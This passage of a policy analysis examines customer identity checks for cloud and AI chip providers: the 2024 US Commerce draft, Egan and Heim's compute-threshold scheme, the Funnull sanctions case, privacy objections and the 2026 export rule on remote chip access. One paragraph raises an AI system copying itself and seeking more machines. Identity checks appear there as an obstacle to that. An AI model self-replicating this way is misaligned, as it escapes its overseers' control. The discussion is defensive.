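Under the draft, a provider could avoid the identity checks by setting up an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program and getting the Department of Commerce to approve it. The provider would list warning signs of abuse, or "red flags", look for them, respond when they appeared, and update the programme as hackers changed their methods. Its senior managers or directors would also have to approve the programme.

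The warning signs include suspicious identity documents, unusual activity on an account, and reports from victims or the police. The provider might then question the customer, accept only trusted forms of payment, suspend the account or call the police. Such a programme could include many of the tools providers already use, such as alerts about cryptocurrency mining or sudden spending. An exempt provider would still have to report foreign training runs, and the department could withdraw the exemption at any time.

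When deciding on an exemption, the department would consider how well the provider supervised its resellers, whether it voluntarily helped the police, and whether it had joined a consortium of companies that share information about abuse. Under the draft, the consortium was expected to make its tools and expertise available to smaller providers. In 2021, some commenters opposed any exemption because they thought it would defeat the purpose of the order.

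The Institute for Security and Technology worked with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that share information about attacks, on the idea of a consortium. Their project aimed to recommend how providers and government agencies could organise one to deter foreign hackers from abusing American cloud services.

A hacker whom one provider has removed can apply to another. The second provider's identity checks miss the connection because it knows nothing about the first account. A consortium could help by letting the two companies compare payment details or log-in addresses from closed accounts, and the second might then refuse the application. They would not need to exchange customer lists, because private set intersection, a cryptographic method, lets two companies find the entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the others.

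Competition law could be an obstacle because the members would be rivals sharing information about customers. US competition authorities have said that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise competition concerns, but a list of unwanted customers could also be used to exclude innocent ones. A provider that relied on the list would need to let people challenge entries.

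### Checks for the largest AI customers only

A few months before the draft rule appeared, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a much narrower scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They were concerned with the most capable AI models, which might help people make weapons or attack computer systems. They also wanted to close a gap in export controls that let Chinese companies use the cloud to rent certain advanced American chips they could not buy.

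They proposed to check only customers whose computing passed a threshold, set at first around the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They cite an estimate that the training cost $50 million, about two million times the $25 that the phishing gang's eight-hour job would cost. The provider could work out a customer's total from its billing records. It would watch for customers nearing the threshold, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent, and would stop any who reached it without passing the check.

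The check would be stricter than the department's. The provider might ask a company to name its directors and senior managers as well as its owners, and to give each key person's date of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number. It would compare names with sanctions and export-control lists and ask the customer for an outline of its plans. The provider would report any customer that matched a government description of high risk, for example because its funding was unclear or its owners had strong ties to a country of concern.

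The table compares the two schemes for the kinds of customer that appear elsewhere in this account of cloud misuse.

| Customer | Commerce's 2024 draft | Egan and Heim's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign phishing gang renting one GPU | Identity check | No check |
| American phishing gang renting one GPU | Provider confirms that the customer is American | No check |
| Foreign company spending $2 million on a training run | Identity check | No check |
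| Foreign company training one of the largest models | Identity check and a report to the government | Strict check, and a report if high-risk |
| American company training one of the largest models | Provider confirms that the customer is American | Strict check, and a report if high-risk |
| Anyone sending prompts to a hosted model | Probably no check | No check |

The narrower scheme has practical advantages. Egan and Heim expected it to cover only a handful of models at first. Customers that large usually negotiate with a sales team and reserve their chips in advance, so the provider already knows them. They have also given similar documents to their banks. Customers who spend a few dollars would keep their privacy.

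The scheme is weak against misuse that needs little computing power, such as fraud, abusive images and covert mining. The paper acknowledges that some small, specialised models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons or more targeted hacking, and leaves these to other safeguards. Of the misuse discussed here, the scheme would mainly catch undeclared large-scale training and rentals by companies that export rules exclude. The threshold would need regular updates as training methods improve.

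A customer could also divide its work to stay under the threshold. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers responded by making smaller deposits, a practice that Congress later made a crime. Like Seferis and Fist, the two authors wanted providers to share information about such customers. They thought the government could also investigate suspicious companies itself, since few would rent computing on this scale.

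They add an unusual reason for identity checks. An AI system that tried to copy itself might look for more machines to run on, and requiring a verified person or company to open an account would be one obstacle. Their own threshold would not trigger a check, because a copy of a model may need only a few chips. Under a general check like the department's, the provider would at least have to identify the customer, provided that the system posed as foreign or could not pass as an American.

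The two proposals are compatible. Egan and Heim suggested combining their scheme with the 2021 order, so that every customer would face a light check and only the largest would face a thorough one. The 2024 draft partly did this by adding a requirement to report large training runs. But like the 2021 order, it did not cover American developers.

### Funnull and accounts in other people's names

In May 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Funnull Technology, a Philippine company, and its administrator. The Treasury said Funnull bought IP addresses in bulk from major cloud companies around the world and sold them to criminals, who used them to host fake investment sites. The scammers usually befriended their victims online and then persuaded them to invest in cryptocurrency. Americans had reported losing more than $200 million on sites linked to Funnull.

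Browsers reach a website through its IP address. An address at a well-known cloud also serves thousands of legitimate sites, so a bank or phone company that blocked a whole range of such addresses would cut its customers off from many of those sites. Scammers therefore had good reason to pay for these addresses. The cloud companies' customer, however, was Funnull, or an account working for it, rather than the people running the scams.

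The draft rule would have treated Funnull as a foreign customer and required providers to verify its name, address, payment details and owners. That might not have stopped Funnull, because it was a registered company with a real business before the sanctions. A provider could have formed a "reasonable belief" about Funnull's identity without learning what Funnull's customers did with the IP addresses.

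The reseller rules fit the case better. A foreign company that rents cloud capacity to sell it on is a reseller, so Funnull's suppliers would have had to make sure that it verified its own customers. A company that made its money from scammers could have written a sound verification programme and ignored it. But once researchers or victims reported the scam sites, a supplier would have had evidence that the reseller was failing to prevent abuse, and a fixed period in which to act. Without the rule, each provider decides how much evidence it needs and how quickly to respond.

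All this assumes that Funnull rented in its own name. Amazon said in early 2025 that accounts linked to Funnull had obtained its services by fraud and had never paid. If so, Amazon may have learned little from the names on the accounts, and checking documents would have helped only if it had exposed the fraud. Bulk orders for IP addresses that soon host hundreds of similar sites are probably a better warning than the name on an account. A provider could look for such orders under the exemption programme, or even if there were no rule.

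Criminals can get round identity checks by using stolen accounts, because the real owners have already passed the checks. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a "robust criminal market" for stolen cloud credentials, often for dormant accounts. The owner of a dormant account is less likely to notice a strange log-in. Stricter checks when customers sign up would not have stopped the Storm-2139 thieves, who also used other people's accounts.

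The draft rule would help a little with stolen accounts, since providers would record the IP address of each log-in and periodically confirm customers' details. The Department of Commerce also asked whether foreign customers should have to provide their details again when they return to an account after two years of inactivity. Two-factor authentication and alerts about unusual spending would probably help more with stolen accounts than better information about the owner.

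Shell companies, which do little or no business, can hide who controls them. Egan and Heim hoped a new US register would make them less useful. From January 2024, companies registered in the United States were to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the requirement then applied mainly to foreign companies registered to do business there.

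A provider therefore has less to check a customer's claims against than the two authors expected. This matters most for American companies, because under the draft rule a company that appears to have only American owners faces no further checks. A foreign customer who could hide behind such a company would escape the rule. For the largest rentals, a provider or an investigator could visit the company's offices and ask where its money comes from, but nobody would do that for an account that spends $25.

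### The privacy objection and the example of banking

Industry groups disliked the draft. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told the department that the rule had "fatal flaws" and would harm companies, internet users who value their privacy and, in the end, national security. In 2021, some commenters had warned that determined hackers would get past identity checks, and others had warned that the threat of restrictions would drive foreign customers to foreign providers.

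The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a broader case in 2026 against identity checks throughout the AI industry. Its main example is a business that has to tell an AI developer how many of its accounts will do security work and what the work involves. The developer would be building a list of which companies were testing which systems and where the weaknesses were, and an intruder or a dishonest employee could steal that list. Cato also argued that researchers and journalists might stop asking legitimate questions, or move to open-weight models that no American company can monitor.

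That example only partly fits the 2024 draft. The Department of Commerce did not propose requiring ordinary customers to describe their work or providers to keep customers' prompts. Most customer details would stay with the providers, not in a government database, and providers would have to limit which employees could see them. The comparison is closer for large training runs, because the government would receive a description of the job.

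The rule would reduce foreign customers' privacy whether or not the checks caught any hackers. A provider would hold home addresses, payment details and dated log-in records for every foreign customer. Providers already hold much of this for many customers, but the rule would oblige all of them to collect it and keep it for at least two years. A leak could endanger a journalist who rents a server abroad because her own government watches local ones.

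The Cato Institute also doubts that such checks work. It points to the Bank Secrecy Act, the US law behind the reports on large cash transactions, and cites figures for a single year: $59 billion in compliance costs, 28 million reports, and 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, the tax agency. On those numbers:

28,000,000 reports ÷ 275 investigations ≈ 102,000 reports for each investigation

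The ratio may understate the law's benefit, because other agencies also use the reports and the law may deter some criminals from using banks. Still, Congress found in 2001 that the volume of reports was interfering with law enforcement. An AI developer that faced fines for missing a dangerous customer would have a similar reason to report everyone it was unsure about.

The cloud proposal is less likely than the banking law to produce a flood of reports. Providers would not have to report each new account to the government, only foreign customers training the largest models. The department's highest cost estimate, $172 million, is about 0.3 per cent of the banking figure. That estimate leaves out foreign resellers' costs and, like any agency's forecast about its own rule, could prove too low.

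The critics have a stronger point on benefits. The department said it lacked the data to put a value on them. It argued that attacks misusing cloud services are costly and that the checks would make some easier to trace, but it didn't estimate how many attacks they would prevent. The Cato Institute would first try heavier penalties, better-funded investigators and stronger security, and measure the results. The 2024 rule never took effect, so it has produced no results to measure either.

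The history of customer checks at banks also supports the argument that rules fail when nobody enforces them. Egan and Heim report that banks largely ignored the reporting duty from 1972 until 1985, when the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports increased sharply. This shows that penalties change what companies do, but it leaves open whether the public gained, because more reports do not necessarily mean more crimes solved.

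Even the Cato Institute accepts identity checks in some situations, such as when a developer gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems. A similar argument supports checking the largest renters of AI chips, because there are few of them and each could do unusually serious damage. Checks on everyone who rents a server would need stronger evidence to justify them, because they would affect far more people and the customers they target have the most reason to lie.

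### What an identity adds after an incident

A provider learns very little about what a customer is computing by verifying the customer's name, as Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military showed. A hospital, a student and a member of a phishing gang can all pass an identity check.

A customer's name is more informative when a rule depends on who the customer is. Sanctions are the simplest example, because the provider only has to compare the customer's verified name and owners with a sanctions list. Knowing who the customer is can also make other signals more useful. Egan and Heim suggest asking large customers what they plan to do and comparing their answers with how they use the machines.

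With small customers, the rule would help mostly after someone has reported a crime. Suppose a bank traces fake emails to a server rented by a phishing gang. Today the provider may be able to give the police an email address that no longer works and a stolen card number. Under the draft rule it would also have an address, a telephone number, the evidence it used to verify them and a record of log-ins. The details the customer gave may be false, but the provider records the log-ins itself, and they may reveal a careless offender's real location. The same card, telephone number or log-in address may also appear on other accounts.

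Those links could help providers as well as the police. Closing the gang's account achieves little if the gang can open another in five minutes. Requiring a new identity that passes a check for every account would make starting again slower and more expensive. The draft would also require providers to explain how they would stop foreign customers who had failed verification from opening new accounts.

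Customer records may be of limited use to investigators. A correct name may belong to someone in a country that does not cooperate with American police. A foreign reseller may hold the records and be slow to hand them over, or its records may be inaccurate. The record might also be gone, because the proposal would require providers to keep it for only two years after the account was last used. If criminals had stolen the account, the record would lead police to its owner.

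## The 2026 US rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies

The Commerce Department does not appear to have finished its 2024 proposal on identity checks, but since November 2026 one of its export controls has pushed data centres outside the United States to find out who is renting their chips. Export controls are rules about which goods and technology companies may send abroad. Since 2022, American companies have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The controls dealt with shipments, and for several years it was unclear whether they also stopped Chinese companies from renting the same chips in another country.

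### How renting fell outside the sales rules

A Malaysian firm could buy 1,000 advanced chips, install them near Kuala Lumpur and rent them to a company in Shanghai. The customer would send its program and data over the internet and get the results back the same way, so it could use the chips without any of them entering China.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, had advised companies that its regulations did not cover such a service. The bureau reasoned that a company providing computing capacity does not send the user any goods, software or technology, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale.

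In October 2023 the bureau extended the licence requirement to chips bound for other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. A Chinese company therefore could not avoid the requirement by buying through a subsidiary abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the May 2026 guidance in which the bureau confirmed this. But the 2023 rule did not expressly cover an independent foreign firm that bought the chips itself and rented them to Chinese customers (National Law Review, 2026).

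In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader rule that might have settled the question, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to the National Law Review, Chinese companies as a result could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent them.

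Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips in the same period. The National Law Review links this to demand from China, which is plausible, but import figures don't separate chips that served Chinese tenants from those that served other customers or were smuggled onwards.

Megaspeed, a chip-renting company in Singapore, shows how little the public may know about a particular operator. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch report that the US government wanted to put Megaspeed on a list of restricted companies. This second-hand account does not establish whether Megaspeed broke a rule or who used its chips. Restricting one company would leave other operators free to offer the same service, whereas the new BIS rule applies to any data centre with certain customers.

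### What the rule controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so companies must obey it while the government is still collecting comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Because of a presidential order, it uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". It covers the same kind of chips that companies already use for ordinary AI models.

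The rule's central provision requires a company to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted companies. TPP, or total processing performance, is the government's measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum over many chips. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

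The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the bureau treats a change to a prohibited use as a transfer, even if the chips stay in the same building under the same operator. If the Malaysian firm bought its chips lawfully to serve local customers, it would need a licence before renting them to the company in Shanghai.

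Data centres that already served restricted companies on a significant scale must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027 if they want to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", which could cut them off from new American chips. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

American export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. The bureau has removed that exemption here, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by buying foreign-made servers with American chips inside.

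The rule's wording does not cover data centres in the United States, as the National Law Review explains, because the chips in them have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 1,000 chips in Virginia without triggering this licence requirement, although sanctions and other restrictions would still apply. The 2024 identification proposal would have required the American provider to verify that customer's identity.

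The rule also requires companies to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of chips being sent on illegally. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments monthly. The rule also leaves foreign chip factories fewer ways to make advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence.

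### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of calculations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit calculations a second:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

So 757 H100s stay just under the threshold and 758 exceed it. The National Law Review worked out similar figures for other hardware:

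| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Renting 758 H100s for 30 days at $3 per chip per hour would cost about $1.6 million. The chips fill 95 eight-chip servers, which together need about a megawatt of power before cooling, a small amount for a modern data centre. In May 2025 the bureau told exporters to look closely at sites above 10 megawatts. The new threshold is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer every year without a licence.

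Most of the misuse described in earlier sections falls far below the threshold. The phishing gang's single H100 has about 0.13 per cent of the threshold, and an eight-chip server has about 1 per cent. The busiest nudify site, on the rough estimate of 17 GPUs, would reach only 2.2 per cent if they were all H100s. A data centre could meet all its duties under the new section without learning that such customers existed.

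The threshold matters more for training large models. A restricted company that rents 757 H100s and achieves 40 per cent of their peak speed can perform about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations in 30 days. It would need about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and more than ten years to reach the former US reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Few developers would wait that long, so the rule constrains the largest training runs. It is much less of a limit on adapting finished models. On Ansari's figures, the same 757 chips could adapt a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in about four days.

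TPP also measures speed and, unlike compute accounting, does not count how long the chips are used. A customer who rents 758 H100s for four hours, which costs about $9,000, has access to as much TPP as one who rents them for a year. If the bureau counts a short rental in full, data centres will have to watch customers' peak use as well as their monthly bills.

### Adding up chips across sites and customers

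An operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips between two connected sites. The threshold covers "linked data centers", which share resources, balance work and copy data between them as one system. The link can be digital, so the sites may be in different countries. If a restricted company uses 400 H100s in Japan and another 400 in Malaysia:

400 × 15,832 ≈ 6.3 million TPP at each site

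6.3 million + 6.3 million ≈ 12.7 million TPP

Neither site exceeds the threshold alone, but together they do if they are linked. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the machines that serve restricted companies separate from the rest. This would make the chips in those machines easier to count, and might let an operator serve more of these companies without a licence if the bureau accepted that the sites were no longer linked.

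According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule does not make clear whether an operator must add together the computing power rented by different customers. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from one data centre, each has about 4.7 million TPP, but together they have 14.2 million. A cautious operator would use the combined total, and might turn away the third company.

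Conversely, when a customer rents from several unrelated suppliers, each may see an amount below the threshold. For this reason, Seferis and Fist's proposal for detecting split training runs relies on providers sharing records. Under the new rule, a supplier might learn about the others' contracts only by asking the customer.

### Checking the customer's customers

Much of the rule's effect depends on the word "knowledge". As in the 2024 proposal, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. The bureau now also expects a chip seller to find out how the data centre screens its own customers, and to be able to show the results.

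The check must cover whether Chinese or other restricted owners hold or control any of those customers, directly or through other companies. The bureau says this is to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructuring or spin-offs. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the seller faces a "red flag". Unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale, the law presumes that it knew of a prohibited use.

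This presumption gives the seller a reason to ask about a good customer's tenants, when it might otherwise prefer to know as little as possible. A data centre that refuses to answer may now lose its supply of chips, even if none of its tenants is Chinese.

The duty to collect information also passes down the supply chain. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that a seller who ships without a licence must tell the recipient that the recipient will need one if it later provides restricted access. The recipient must also follow the bureau's know-your-customer guidance. A chip may go from its maker to a server company, then a data centre, then a cloud firm that rents capacity there. Each company has to rely on what the next one says about its customers.

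The bureau and lawyers already describe the ownership test differently. The bureau's summary uses the location of a company's or its ultimate parent's headquarters. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also includes companies owned or controlled by people or firms in a restricted country. A Singapore start-up with no parent company and one controlling shareholder in Beijing could therefore be covered under Jones Day's description but not the bureau's. Under either description, the screening has to reveal that shareholder.

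Such checks are realistic for rentals of this size because few customers spend more than $1 million a month. Shell companies remain a problem, as they were for the 2024 proposal.

The checks could also expose commercial secrets, because a data centre may have promised not to name its tenants, and its chip supplier may also sell to the tenants' competitors. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects companies to amend their contracts so they can obtain the information. Customers will probably ask for limits on how far up the supply chain it can be shared.

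### When the provider has to know what the customer is doing

An operator could meet the requirements described so far by checking identities and counting chips. But the explanation published with the rule also covers some customers who are not restricted themselves. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the licence requirement can apply if the data centre's customer is training models for a restricted company, taking part in such training, or only providing models to one.

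Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the rule "looks through the direct customer" to the company that benefits. If a Singapore software company with no Chinese owners rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a bank in Beijing, the company that benefits is the bank, even if it has no account with the data centre and never pays it. The operator's records would show a Singaporean customer and a busy cluster.

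The wording about providing models could apply even more broadly. A company might give a Chinese client a copy of a trained model, or keep the model on its rented chips and let the client send it questions. Managed AI services do the latter for thousands of customers at once. The bureau may have to clarify whether this counts as providing a model, and how much of a shared cluster's TPP to attribute to each client.

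The other provision that depends on the work itself is an exclusion for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which products an online shop shows a customer or which video an app plays next. A data centre doesn't need a licence for these systems, which the bureau says do not pose the same threat to national security. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) notes that companies must report their use of the exclusion to the bureau.

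To apply it, an operator has to know what the chips are doing, and a single tenant may do several things. Take a Chinese shopping company that rents 2,000 H100s for its recommender system:

2,000 × 15,832 ≈ 31.7 million TPP, all for recommendations: excluded

800 × 15,832 ≈ 12.7 million TPP moved to training a chatbot: above the threshold

The bill would be the same in both cases. The operator would have to notice a change in two-fifths of the machines.

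| What the operator needs to establish | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| How many chips restricted companies can use | Billing records |
| Which sites count as linked | The operator's own network plans |
| Who owns the customer | Company documents and ownership registers |
| Whether the customer trains or supplies models for someone else | Contracts, payments and direct questions |
| Whether a job is a recommender system | Declarations, audits, perhaps hardware readings or attestation |

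The simplest way for the operator to learn about the work is to require a large tenant to state in writing what it will run, who commissioned any model it trains and who will receive the result. The contract could allow an audit and let the operator end the rental if the answers were false. The tenant could still lie, but the operator could compare the written answers with later evidence, as Egan and Heim proposed for the largest AI customers.

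Business records may provide some of that evidence. In Microsoft's review of its Israeli military contracts, messages and documents could supply context that billing data lacked. A data centre's sales staff may have a presentation in which a tenant names its clients. An operator that sells only through a website would have few such records.

Hardware readings could help with part of the recommender question. Workload classification can distinguish training from inference, but a recommender system needs both, so the classifier would have to recognise the type of model. The best classifier in Tang and colleagues' benchmark usually did, but some newer recommender systems use the same basic design as language models. An operator could more easily look for changes, such as 800 machines suddenly behaving differently from the other 1,200, and ask the tenant why.

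Attestation could in principle provide stronger proof by showing that the machines had loaded an approved recommender program, without revealing any of the shoppers' data to the operator. The tenant would need suitable hardware on every machine and would have to produce a new proof whenever it changed its program, which large online companies do constantly. No one appears to have built such a system for this rule.

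None of these technical methods can reveal who commissioned the work. The Singapore company's cluster would give the same readings whether the model was for a bank in Beijing or one in Jakarta. A sudden large file transfer to an address in China might be a clue, but a backup can be as large as a model. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. For this part of the rule, operators will depend mostly on contracts, payments and the people they can question.

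### Chips that China may buy

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its policy on selling some advanced chips to customers in China and Macau. It used to presume that it would refuse licences for these sales, but now considers them case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and if the seller meets certain conditions. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, though the MI325X is only 81 TPP below the limit. Nvidia's B200 is well above it.

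The conditions in the Federal Register cap total shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped for use in the United States. The buyer must also run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access, for example by companies or users that the export rules prohibit. Without these checks, a Chinese cloud firm could buy chips with a licence and rent them to a military laboratory that would never have received a licence itself.

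That condition relies on checks by a company in China, which may be hard for an American seller to confirm. A data centre in Malaysia can lose access to chips if it does not answer its supplier's questions. A Chinese buyer could also lose future licences, but Chinese law or official pressure may stop it from telling an American company who its customers are.

Under the January policy, a seller needs a licence to send one H200 to a company in China, while the new rule allows a foreign data centre to rent 757 of them to the same company without a licence. This difference may make sense to a government mainly worried about large clusters, because a rental can end in minutes and a shipped chip is hard to recover. It also means Chinese companies with moderate needs still have a reason to rent abroad.

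### The argument over legal authority

WilmerHale argues that the bureau appears to be claiming wider powers than before under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the chip controls. The Act lets the government control exports of goods and technology, but the new rule in effect controls a service, which a foreign company may be providing. WilmerHale contrasts this with the bureau's earlier advice that computing capacity was outside the regulations.

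The bureau also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to deal with the same problem. Li reports in the DIGITIMES Asia article *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in mid-January 2026. It was still a proposal when WilmerHale wrote in November. One argument is that if the bureau needed this law to control remote access, it cannot have had the power already. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

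The bureau calls its rule "a logical extension of existing controls". Its legal case is stronger than the critics' summary suggests, because the licence requirement applies to chips that someone exports or transfers, and the regulations define a transfer within a foreign country to include a change in how an item is used. On that view the bureau controls what happens to American chips, as it has long controlled ordinary goods that a buyer might use to make weapons. Agencies often ask Congress to confirm a disputed power, so support for a bill does not prove that an agency lacked that power.

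The hardest case for the bureau is a data centre that bought its chips years ago and accepts a new tenant. The operator has not sent the chips to anyone, so whether it has "transferred" them depends on how broadly the word is read. A challenger might struggle to get a court to decide the question, because the 2018 Act exempts the bureau's decisions from much of the law that American courts ordinarily use to review regulations.

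The bureau also claims that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals. In its view, chips were "for an entity" in China if a Chinese company was the main user of the data centre. The National Law Review describes a 50 per cent test. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about past data centres "contestable". If the bureau is right, companies that relied on the earlier advice may have been breaking the law for three years.

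The older test and the new threshold catch different data centres. Compare a small site with 100 H100s, of which a Chinese company rents 60, with a large one that has 100,000 H100s and rents 1,000 to the same company:

| Site | Restricted company's share | Aggregate TPP it can use | Older test, as the bureau reads it | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | About 950,000 | Probably met | Not met |
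| Large | 1% | About 15.8 million | Not met | Met |

If the bureau applies the older test without a minimum size, an operator below 12 million TPP is not necessarily safe. The 90-day period for existing data centres is also hard to reconcile with the claim that some of their rentals were illegal from the start. The government may have meant the period as a practical way to bring operators into the licensing system, but it is still unclear whether they could be penalised for earlier years.

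WilmerHale also sees a disagreement inside the government. The bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for a regulation that the bureau has to enforce.

### The first deadlines

Shipments already on their way when the rule appeared had 30 days, until 19 December, to arrive under the old terms. Data centres with existing Chinese tenants must decide before 17 February whether to reduce the tenants' use, end the contracts, or apply for a licence that may not arrive in time.

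Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the deadline applies to a "significant volume" of computing power, a term the rule does not define there. An operator might assume this means 12 million TPP, the figure used elsewhere, but a lower threshold would require more licences. The law firms raising these questions earn fees from worried companies, so their notes may overstate the burden. The missing definition is still a problem, because an operator has less than three months to act.

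Small cloud firms will probably find the checks hardest. A large operator can assign a team to trace ownership and answer suppliers' questions, while a small one may not know who its resellers' customers are. A chip seller with more orders than it can fill has little reason to wait while a small firm finds out, even if that firm has done nothing wrong.

Some governments in the region are collecting their own information. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Officials could use both figures to check whether an operator had roughly as many chips running as it claimed, but they would still need its customer records to learn who was renting the chips.
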